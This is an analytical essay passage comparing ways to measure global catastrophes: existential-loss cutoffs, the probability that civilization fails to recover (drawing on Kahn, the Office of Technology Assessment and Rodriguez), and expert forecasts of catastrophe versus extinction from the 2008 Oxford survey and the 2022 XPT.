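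Her preferred definition covers any event that permanently removes a large share of humanity's expected value. She requires the loss to be permanent to exclude a hypothetical case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. This could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would, but it is very different from the dangers that people actually face.

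### How large and how permanent a loss

Greaves suggests that α might be 90 per cent, but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She is content to leave α vague because the concept itself is vague, and a vague α still decides many cases.

Suppose two regimes could each seize control of the world. Regime A would have a 20 per cent chance of lasting forever, and Regime B a 60 per cent chance. If a regime lasts, humanity's future is worth no more than extinction, and if it falls, humanity recovers fully. Ignoring the harm done in the meantime, Regime A would reduce the expected value of humanity's future by 20 per cent and Regime B by 60 per cent.

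| Test | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 50 per cent cutoff | Not existential | Existential |
| Expected value, 90 per cent cutoff | Not existential | Not existential |
| Value of the best possible future | Not existential | Not existential |
| Actual value, judged afterwards | Existential if it lasts (20 per cent chance) | Existential if it lasts (60 per cent chance) |

A loss of 20 per cent of Bostrom's estimated 10^16 future lives would be about 1.6 million times the number of deaths in his 15 per cent benchmark. Four successive events that each removed 20 per cent of the remaining expected value would together remove 59 per cent, yet none of them would be an existential catastrophe.

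Because the cutoff is a fraction of whatever value remains, much smaller losses can also qualify as existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping, and then an event that removes this chance. They count both the takeover and the later event as existential catastrophes. If the chance of escape was 1 per cent, the takeover destroyed 99 per cent of the original expected value and the later event destroyed the remaining 1 per cent. Regime A does not qualify, although it destroys twenty times as much value as that later event.

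Cotton-Barratt and Ord also use this regime to question Bostrom's word "permanent". If people escape after the takeover, the loss wasn't permanent, so the takeover wouldn't meet his definition of an existential catastrophe. Their own definition, based on expected value, lets them call the takeover a catastrophe and the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future.

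How permanent a loss seems also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. A 100,000-year dictatorship would oppress about 4,000 generations but take up only 0.01 per cent of a billion-year future, compared with 10 per cent of a million-year future.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for setting extinction apart from other disasters comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes in his 2013 paper, he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last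 1 per cent could prevent nearly all of civilized history.

A war that killed 99 per cent of today's population would cause 8.2 billion deaths, and killing the survivors as well would add only 83 million. If those survivors would otherwise have 10^16 descendants, killing them would also prevent over a million times as many lives as the war ended.

However, the argument assumes that the survivors would probably recover. If peace guaranteed humanity's full future and a failure to recover made that future worthless, Parfit's ordering would hold only if the chance of recovery were above about one half. If the 83 million survivors had only a 30 per cent chance, for example, the 99 per cent war would already remove 70 per cent of the future's expected value, and killing everyone would remove the other 30 per cent.

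### What people judge

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's claim about how most people judge human extinction. In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said that extinction would be bad. In the main experiments, participants compared extinction with near-extinction.

The researchers asked 1,251 British participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people (Parfit used 99), and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". In the control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 found extinction uniquely bad.

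Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included an instruction to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and much better future for humanity if it survived. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. Among people with the expected ranking, the table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

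| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 per cent | 19 per cent | 37 per cent |
| Zebras | 44 per cent | 35 per cent | Not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47 per cent | 29 per cent | Not tested |
| Long-term consequences | 50 per cent | 39 per cent | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77 per cent | 67 per cent | 77 per cent |

Each change made people significantly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, except that among Americans the difference between sterilisation and the control fell just short of statistical significance.

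Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term unless something prompts them to consider it. This fits the results but can't be the whole explanation, because at least half of the participants who read the prompt still thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the greater difference. Some of them may have doubted that the future would be good. In the first survey, people expected it to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. The utopian version asks participants to assume an excellent future, so it measures their views about that future rather than the one they expect.

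*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people also don't weigh extinction by multiplying its badness by its probability. About 70 per cent of the American and Chinese participants thought extinction in the next 100 years would be bad. Of Americans asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought that extinction would need a 30 per cent chance of happening this century to become the top priority, a far higher chance than Parfit's view would require.

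### Objections and replies

The case for treating extinction as uniquely bad depends on population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. The case is easy to make under totalism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Person-affecting views, roughly speaking, judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, so it is unclear whether preventing future births is bad on these views. Greaves adds that someone who strongly prioritizes reducing suffering, or who thinks humans greatly harm other animals, might not regard early extinction as bad at all.

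These views would change the metric's results as well as its importance. If only people alive today mattered, the value of the future would be roughly the value of the rest of their lives. Killing 15 per cent of them, with a typical mix of ages, would destroy about 15 per cent of that value. A disaster that killed half would reach a 50 per cent cutoff even if the survivors rebuilt everything. Greaves accepts that anyone who doesn't think extinction enormously bad would need a different benchmark, though she expects many of them would still want a term that covers permanent dictatorship.

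Bostrom replies that the concern doesn't depend on totalism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project that people owe some loyalty to. Bostrom also suggests that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These are reasons to prevent extinction, but they can't be used to determine whether a loss of potential is 20 per cent or 60.

Another objection is that nobody can measure the value of the future. Bostrom's own estimates run from 10^16 lives, if people stay on Earth, to 10^52, if civilization spreads through space and future minds run on computers. By comparison, estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic differ by a factor of about six. A defender can answer that stating the loss as a fraction of the future's value doesn't require knowing the total, since extinction eliminates 100 per cent of it whatever its size.

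That answer works only if the expected value is clearly positive. Suppose the future has an even chance of being worth +100 or −98, for an expected value of 1. An event that lowers the chance of the good outcome from 50 to 49 per cent reduces expected value by 1.98, or 198 per cent, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that people may know little or nothing about whether the future has positive net value. It finds that if this ignorance is deep enough, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

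Luke Kemp's objection is more practical. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) repeats the complaint from *Climate Endgame*, on which he was lead author, that humanity's potential depends on one's values. He concludes that existing definitions of "existential" do not help anyone assess catastrophic risk. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk and then work out what its potential is, in a "Long Reflection" that Kemp describes as a centuries-long worldwide philosophical conversation. Kemp sees a paradox in trying to minimise risks to something that nobody can define until the risks are gone.

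His example is *Limits to Growth*, a 1970s report whose computer model predicted that unchecked growth in population and the economy would end in collapse. If the report is right, continued growth could bring catastrophe. But if humanity deliberately limited growth to stay within what the planet can bear, it might never reach technological maturity, which would also be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Kemp would study catastrophe separately from ethical questions about the long-run future, using the levels of population loss in *Climate Endgame*.

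Bostrom had offered an answer to the paradox ten years earlier. Because people may be badly confused about what is valuable, he thinks they should keep their options open until they understand it better. This reasoning works well for extinction and permanent collapse, which would close off almost every option, whatever people value. It works less well for a comfortable world that stops growing, which is a great loss only if the value of technological maturity is already clear. Even then, the stagnation has to be permanent. Bostrom regards a delay of several million years as brief, so a few centuries of restraint would not count.

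Greaves considers a purely descriptive definition, which is close to what Kemp wants. She doubts its advantages and notes that the only existing descriptive definitions are based on extinction. She would keep the concept evaluative and let scientists study particular events, such as a permanent dictatorship, in neutral terms. Kemp's measures are far easier to apply to evidence, but they would not capture a dictatorship that killed few people, and a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would score almost the same as one that killed everyone.

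### Losses below the cutoff

Bostrom's 2013 paper recommended maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise the rule for neglecting smaller losses. They argue that it makes sense only if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, an assumption they reject. Values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become fixed in the coming century, and people could influence which ones become fixed. A world that fixed somewhat worse values might lose 20 per cent of its value forever, as in the example of Regime A, and maxipok would ignore the loss.

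A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to a summary titled *Against Maxipok*, defended a weaker assumption: that most changes that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would cost the world more than 90 per cent of its potential value. If so, it would hardly matter whether the cutoff was a loss of 50 or 90 per cent. If losses are spread more evenly, as MacAskill and Assadi's argument suggests, any cutoff will leave out some very large losses.

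In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, William MacAskill (2025) earlier questioned the emphasis on survival, arguing that even if humanity survives, its future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could be. If that fraction were 10 per cent on average, raising it to 20 per cent would add as much value as extinction would destroy. Greaves's definition measures losses from what people can already expect, so falling short of the best future does not count as an existential catastrophe.

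Disasters with full recovery may also be worse than Parfit's comparison implies. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that extinction risk mitigation is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. One possible reason is that a population may never catch up after a disaster. If 15 per cent of people died and every later generation was 15 per cent smaller than it would have been, 15 per cent of all future lives would be lost, or 1.5 × 10^15 on Bostrom's estimate. Even if civilization completely recovered its technology and institutions, this loss would be over a million times the number of people killed.

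## Probability that civilization does not recover

The probability of non-recovery is the chance, given that a disaster has happened, that humanity fails to regain a stated level of civilization within a stated time. Whether a reduced population ever catches up is one part of recovery.

Bostrom's output benchmark already contains a rough test of recovery: whether GDP returns to half its old level within a decade. That test has a yes-or-no answer once the decade is over, but the probability of non-recovery is an estimate, so two people who agree about every death and ruined city could still score the same event differently. The estimate also leaves out how likely the event is. If a war has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and a 5 per cent chance of non-recovery if it does, the chance of a war without recovery is 0.5 per cent.

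### The level and the time allowed

Population is the easiest level to define. The table shows how many years survivors would need to return to the old total at three constant growth rates. World population doubled to its present size in about fifty years, which is growth of 1.4 per cent a year. Before industrialisation it usually grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year.

| Share killed | 0.1 per cent growth a year | 1 per cent | 2 per cent |
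|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 693 years | 70 years | 35 years |
| 90 per cent | 2,304 years | 231 years | 116 years |
| 99 per cent | 4,607 years | 463 years | 233 years |
| 99.99 per cent | 9,215 years | 926 years | 465 years |

If the definition allows a century for recovery, a population that has lost half its members recovers at 1 per cent annual growth but not at 0.1 per cent, and one that has lost 99 per cent doesn't recover at either rate. If it allows five centuries, the second population also recovers at 1 per cent growth. Population can also fail to recover for reasons that have little to do with the disaster. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and if survivors kept having small families, the population might never return to its old size, even if they were healthy and rich.

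Farming is a much lower bar, and humanity might never fall below it. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in a 2020 study of collapse, puts the number of subsistence farmers alive today at between 1 and 2 billion. Industry is a far higher bar, and here the time allowed can decide the answer almost by itself. Suppose that a disaster leaves only farming villages, and that in each century their descendants have a 5 per cent chance of building an industrial economy again. The chance that they still have none after *n* centuries is

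*0.95^n*

If civilization has a constant 5 per cent chance of recovering in each century, the probability that it has not recovered is 95 per cent after one century, 60 per cent after ten, and 0.6 per cent after a hundred. The 5 per cent is invented, but with any constant chance, non-recovery goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible as the deadline lengthens.

Without a deadline, the chance that civilization does not recover falls to zero unless something can end the process first. If the survivors also face a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the chance that they never rebuild industry is about 2 per cent. Whether they ever recover therefore depends on the ratio of the extinction rate to the recovery rate, and nobody has measured either.

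### Kahn's years of recuperation

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. He made an early attempt to rank disasters by recovery. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he disputed the common belief that a thermonuclear war would end civilization. He called such a war a "limited catastrophe" and thought its limits might depend sharply on a country's preparations.

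Herman Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table titled "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs numbers of dead with the time the economy would need to recuperate. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*, the table starts at 2 million casualties. *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blog post that defends him, says the recovery times vary by a factor of 100, depending on how much damage cities suffer. Nicoll's review of the book, *I am not going to explain how much of my courtship doctrine* (2014), paraphrases Kahn's argument that a war in which the United States lost a third of its people and two generations of economic growth would be terrible, but clearly less bad than one in which it lost nine-tenths of its people and a century of growth.

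Recovery times in Kahn's table range from about a year to a century, a roughly 100-fold increase. Deaths rise about 80-fold, to nine-tenths of the American population in 1960, or about 160 million people. Because deaths and recovery time increase together at similar rates, ranking Kahn's wars by either gives the same order. Kahn assumed that the country would recover in every case. He asked how long recovery would take and gave no probability that it would fail.

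Kahn used the table to argue for civil defence. Arms Control Wonk's *Its only 20 million killed* (2004) quotes his claim that feasible measures might keep American casualties to between 2 and 20 million instead of 50 to 100 million. If recovery time rises in proportion to deaths, rebuilding would then take about a decade at worst instead of at least three decades. He also thought that war "would not preclude normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors".

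Kahn based his optimism partly on the Soviet Union's recovery from the Second World War, an example given in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his writings (Wohlstetter, 2010). German forces occupied an area containing 40 per cent of Soviet people and industry, and the country lost a third of its wealth, yet it rebuilt in six years. But the Soviet state survived, and so did the factories and farms behind the front. A country whose cities had all burned on the same day would have no such base, so the example is more relevant to the mild end of Kahn's table than to the severe end.

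The US Congress later asked its Office of Technology Assessment to describe a nuclear war, and the office declined to supply numbers like Kahn's. Its 1979 report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, calls the speed of economic recovery, and even whether a genuine recovery would be possible, questions that "seem to be beyond calculation". The office did expect the economy to recover in the long run from an attack aimed only at American missile silos and bases, though replacing the dead would take some decades. After a large attack on cities and industry, it said, recovery would require enough people and resources to survive and the survivors to organise themselves.

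The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a few million people, fewer than one might expect, could sustain a reasonably modern economy if circumstances were favourable. But some key industrial skills would be missing, because rural people would be more likely to survive than city-dwellers. In its Soviet case, the Office expected production to fall further after the attack as factories used up their supplies and transport ran out of fuel. Production could therefore be higher a month after an attack than a year after, so an early measurement would be a poor guide to whether the economy would recover.

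### Estimates of survival

Rodriguez made the most detailed attempt to estimate what happens after a worldwide collapse. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government) produce little or nothing for more than six months. She asked whether humanity would then go extinct within about a generation. She gave her answers in words rather than numbers, and each applies to a particular set of starting conditions.

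| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left.

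Rodriguez argues that food in shops and stores would keep some survivors alive for between one and ten years, which she calls the grace period, and that they could use this time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. People also lived without modern systems for most of human history, in almost every climate. She puts the smallest population that could restore humanity at 100 to 1,000 people, if the sexes are reasonably balanced. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), an interview with her, gives a figure of 300. At 1 per cent growth a year, 300 people would need about 1,700 years to reach the present population, so under most deadlines even this success would count as non-recovery.

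The most important part of the argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If each group independently has a chance *p* of dying out, then

*chance of extinction = p^(number of groups)*

Suppose that 8 million people survive and that each group of survivors has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, which is very pessimistic. The chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000 if they live in 800 groups of 10,000, 45 per cent if they live in 80 groups of 100,000, and 92 per cent if they live in eight groups of a million. Rodriguez doesn't believe that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99 per cent chance of dying out, so she regards the higher figures as unrealistic.

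The formula assumes that the groups fail independently, and Rodriguez says that any correlation between them would make its estimate of extinction risk too low. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some common cause, such as a long global winter, kills every group at once, the chance of extinction for the 800 groups rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100, and dividing the survivors into more groups cannot bring it below 1 per cent. She responds that few causes act evenly across the whole planet, and that even a nuclear winter would probably spare farming in parts of the Southern Hemisphere.

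Rodriguez also reports evidence against her view. Well-equipped European explorers, such as those on the Franklin expedition in the Arctic and the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia, died in places where local people were living well, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. Rodriguez replies that subsistence farmers already have this knowledge. If only a tenth of them kept their land, seed and tools, more than 50 million people could feed themselves. This seems a good reply, since those farmers would be working land they already know.

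She describes her work as a first step. She spent 5 to 10 hours on the section about surviving without modern food and water systems, using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews with experts. Few other people have studied the question. According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the interview, no university has a department for the subject, and governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their countries may no longer exist.

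### Estimates of rebuilding

Extinction within a generation is only one way civilization could fail to recover. Rodriguez deliberately leaves out indefinite stagnation, a second catastrophe that strikes the survivors, and a permanent dictatorship. Humanity could survive in all of her scenarios without rebuilding civilization, so a low probability of extinction sets no upper limit on the probability of non-recovery.

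Ord, in *The Precipice*, and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), are both fairly optimistic that survivors of a collapse would rebuild. Much of their case rests on the fact that people began farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, China and Mexico. Survivors with seeds, livestock, books and scrap metal ought to manage it faster than foragers who had no example to follow. The argument is much weaker for industry. The Industrial Revolution happened once, in Britain, and other countries copied it, so nobody can say how often a farming society would industrialise by itself. MacAskill's main worry is that people are burning the most accessible coal, which the first industrial economies relied on and survivors might need to industrialise again.

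There is fairly good evidence that some people would survive nearly any disaster short of the very worst, reasonable evidence that they would farm, and weak evidence that their descendants would industrialise.

Kemp disagrees with the optimists mainly about how collapse comes about. He considers Ord's and MacAskill's assessments of climate change the least convincing so far. Ord puts the chance that climate change leads to an existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and MacAskill finds it hard to see how even extreme warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilization. Kemp objects that collapses have hardly ever had one direct cause. States have fallen when a hazard, often a small one, combined with existing weaknesses and a bad response. Minor changes in climate appear to have contributed to the end of dozens of empires and kingdoms, including the Assyrian, Khmer and Western Roman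 empires.

This is a strong objection to estimates of whether civilization would collapse, but a weaker one to estimates of what happens next, because the same record contains many peoples who rebuilt. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse, Kemp accepts that ordinary people often came through the fall of a state quite well, and that some ended up healthier, since they could go on farming without paying its taxes. He thinks a modern collapse would be far worse, because most people now depend on distant suppliers and could not feed themselves, and because states own nuclear weapons that they might use as they fell apart.

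Kemp and Rodriguez read the same history differently. Rodriguez takes it as evidence that people can live without complex systems, while Kemp stresses how few people still know how to do so. Their claims are partly compatible, since even in her mildest case, Rodriguez expects that if systems did collapse everywhere, only several tens of millions of people, under 1 per cent of humanity, would survive in the long term. That would be enough to prevent extinction, but it would be one of the worst outcomes that anyone in this debate describes.

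### Why the share killed is a poor guide

Rodriguez's mildest case also suggests that the initial death toll can matter less than whether critical systems keep running. Half of humanity dies at first. If farms, power stations and ports stay open, roughly 4 billion people live on, but if they all fail, nearly everyone left dies over the following decade. One expert told her that some resilience specialists expect the world economy to collapse once 40 per cent of people have died or stopped working. Most of her interviewees nevertheless thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail worldwide, and she agrees.

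Whether medieval Europe recovered from the Black Death depends on the test used. The plague killed roughly half of Europeans but did not cause a general collapse. Kings still ruled, courts still sat, and landlords complained about the price of labour. Europe's population, however, took about 150 to 200 years to return to its old level. Europe therefore failed to recover if the test is regaining its population within a century, but it never collapsed if the test is whether government and farming continued.

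Conversely, a society can break under a shock similar to one it had survived. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Mayan city-state that went through two about equally severe droughts. It came through the first with few signs of breakdown, but by the second, war and inequality had divided the city, and that drought coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis.

Depending on the season, a nuclear attack with a higher initial death toll might leave better prospects for the next year's food. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that a January attack might harm farming only indirectly, by destroying machinery or the fuel to run it. Fallout in spring can kill young plants, and fallout just before the harvest would probably make the crop unsafe to gather. But a January attack could well kill more people at once, because blast survivors would face cold and find it hard to dig shelters in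 frozen ground.

The cause of a disaster can also return as civilization recovers. If wars fought with easily made nuclear bombs left nobody able to build another, Bostrom expects survivors to remember how the weapon worked and pass on the knowledge. That knowledge would become usable again "as soon as people learned once again how to make sheet glass" and electric generators. If survivors forgot it, he expects physicists to rediscover it eventually. In his terms, recovery would reopen the vulnerability that the loss of technology had closed.

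Such a world could repeatedly regain farming, towns and windmills, but it could not sustain an industrial economy without a defence against the weapon or far stronger policing. Without either, the chance of non-recovery would be low if recovery means a return to agriculture and close to 100 per cent if it means a lasting return to industry. A definition of recovery therefore needs to state both how soon people must reach a given level and how long they must keep it. A plague that burned itself out could kill just as many people without creating this obstacle to lasting recovery.

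Some technologies add a danger only if another disaster comes first. Kemp discusses cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would have to continue for as long as the greenhouse gases remained. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, decades of postponed warming would arrive within years, just as survivors were trying to plant crops. The technology would not change the first disaster's death toll, but it would make the prospects of recovery much worse.

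### Two events in opposite orders

Non-recovery here means that industry does not return within a thousand years. Event A kills 30 per cent of humanity and has a 0.1 per cent chance of non-recovery. It could be a pandemic that spreads fast, ends within two years and leaves every factory standing. Event B kills 8 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of non-recovery. It could be a war fought with cheap weapons that anybody can still build afterwards.

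| | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Share killed | 30 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Deaths, out of 8.3 billion people | 2.5 billion | 660 million |
| Chance of non-recovery | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |

Event A kills nearly four times the share of people that event B does, but civilization is fifty times as likely not to recover from B. Only A passes Bostrom's cutoff for deaths. B falls short of the 10 per cent that Kemp and colleagues require for global decimation.

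To combine the two metrics, someone has to decide how bad non-recovery is. Let *W* be its badness as a multiple of the badness of killing everyone alive today. The expected harm, as a share of that total, is

*A: 0.30 + 0.001 × W*

*B: 0.08 + 0.05 × W*

A and B are equally bad when *W* is about 4.5. A person who cares only about people now alive would set *W* at 1 or less and find A more than twice as bad as B. A person who counts the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's estimate, and thinks nearly all of them would be lost without recovery, would set *W* at about 1.2 million and find B fifty times as bad as A. Almost all of their disagreement would be about *W*, not about the events.

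The ranking by non-recovery is also much less certain than the ranking by share killed. Historians' estimates of past death tolls often differ by a factor of about five, and a factor of four would be enough to reverse the ranking by share killed. But estimates of the probability of non-recovery could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Event A's probability would then lie between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and Event B's between 0.5 and 50 per cent, so the ranges overlap even though the central estimates differ by a factor of fifty.

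### No worldwide collapse to learn from

The metric's main weakness is the lack of data, because a worldwide collapse has never happened. Every society that has collapsed had neighbours who kept their own crops, tools and writing, and who could trade with the survivors, take them in or conquer them. A recovery rate based on these regional cases would probably be too high for a worldwide collapse.

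During the Cold War, American planners measured nuclear attacks by the people killed and the targets destroyed, although they recognised that survival and recovery would be a more meaningful basis. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the issues of national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis", but it holds in its summary that the effects nobody can calculate matter at least as much as those that people do calculate.

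One reply from defenders of the metric is that the parts of the problem are easier to study than the whole. Biologists can estimate roughly how few people could restore a population, agronomists can work out which crops would grow after a given amount of cooling, and historians can count how many times people invented farming. Before 1492 the Americas were largely isolated from Eurasia, and people there developed farming, cities and writing without its help. This partly answers the point about neighbours, though again only for recovery to pre-industrial levels.

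Another reply is that a rough estimate can be good enough for a particular decision. Rodriguez's calculation shows how pessimistic someone must be about each group, or how strongly the groups' fates must be linked, before extinction becomes likely. This can rule out some claims even though it can't establish the probability of extinction.

Kahn gave a more general defence of numbers in *On Thermonuclear War*. He thought that people could communicate even their intuitions accurately only by using quantities, but he admitted that this could give a false appearance of certainty. The figures in his table let readers see exactly what he believed and argue with it, but an estimate of one year or a hundred years looks like the result of a calculation, and no country had been through a war that would test it.

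## What forecasts show when the cutoff moves

Forecasts can show how much a cutoff matters if the same people estimate the chance of the same hazard at several levels of harm, even though nobody can yet check forecasts of disasters on the scale that Kahn imagined. Researchers did this in 2008 and 2022. Both times, the estimated probability fell as the cutoff rose, but much faster for some hazards than for others.

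### The Oxford survey of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire circulated at a conference in Oxford. Participants gave their best guess at the chance that each hazard would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The table gives the median answers, and its last column divides the chance of a billion deaths by the chance of extinction.

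| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98 per cent | 30 per cent | 4 per cent | 7.5 |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 100 |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 5 |
| All nuclear wars | 30 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 2 |
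| All nuclear terrorism | 15 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 33 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | 1 |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 2 |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a billion deaths would have been about 15 per cent of humanity, the share Bostrom later chose as a threshold for devastation.

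The ranking of the eight hazards changes almost completely when the cutoff moves from a million deaths to extinction. Natural pandemics fall from second to seventh, while superintelligent AI rises from seventh to joint first with molecular nanotechnology weapons (hypothetical weapons that rely on machines able to build things molecule by molecule). The median forecast for AI is 5 per cent at both a billion deaths and extinction, which seems to imply that any AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone.

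The ranking depends partly on how the questions count deaths. Participants estimated total deaths from all wars up to 2100, but only deaths from the largest pandemic. A 92-year total is far more likely to pass a million than the toll of a single event. The figure for wars also includes nuclear wars, so those two rows overlap. COVID-19 has since killed far more than a million people, so one of the forecast events has already happened if the virus had a natural origin.

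Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. This would make the medians too high, probably most of all for extinction, where zero is the most tempting answer. They warn of unpacking bias, where people give an outcome a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen, and of the availability heuristic, where people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. They don't state how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than most. Several respondents named totalitarian world government as a risk, which might not show up at all in answers to a question about deaths.

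### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on the hazards or on existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

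The institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades. Participants also predicted what the others would forecast, and earned higher scores for predicting this more accurately. This rewards understanding other people's opinions, which may or may not go with forecasting accurately.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Of the historical disasters compared earlier, only the Black Death comes close to that threshold. They defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000. Rodriguez thinks a smaller group could restore humanity under good conditions, although she would expect a group that small to die out more often than not.

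The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent. The next table adds the separate hazards. The AI figures come from a post by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figures from another post by the Institute, and the pathogen figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Each ratio is the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of extinction.

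| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Specialists: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13 per cent | 0.38 per cent | 5.6 | 12 per cent | 3 per cent | 4 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4 per cent | 0.074 per cent | 54 | 8 per cent | 0.55 per cent | 15 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 80 | 3 per cent | 1 per cent | 3 |
| Natural pathogens | 1 per cent | 0.0018 per cent | 560 | 0.85 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 85 |
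| Any cause | 9 per cent | 1 per cent | 9 | 20 per cent | 6 per cent | 3.3 |

Each row has a different group of specialists, with about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only 7 for pathogens. The organisers feared that participants would write down dangerous ideas, so they kept these pathogen questions out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards, without discussion.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They ranked natural pathogens third as a cause of catastrophe and last as a cause of extinction. They gave natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes a 0.05 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a twentieth of their figure for natural pathogens, but a 0.0043 per cent chance of causing extinction, more than twice their figure for natural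 pathogens. The specialists ranked AI first for both outcomes, and ranked engineered pathogens below nuclear weapons for catastrophe but above them for extinction.

Inverting the ratios gives a rough estimate of how often a catastrophe would end in extinction. For the superforecasters, the estimate is about 18 per cent for AI and 2 per cent for nuclear weapons. It is rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

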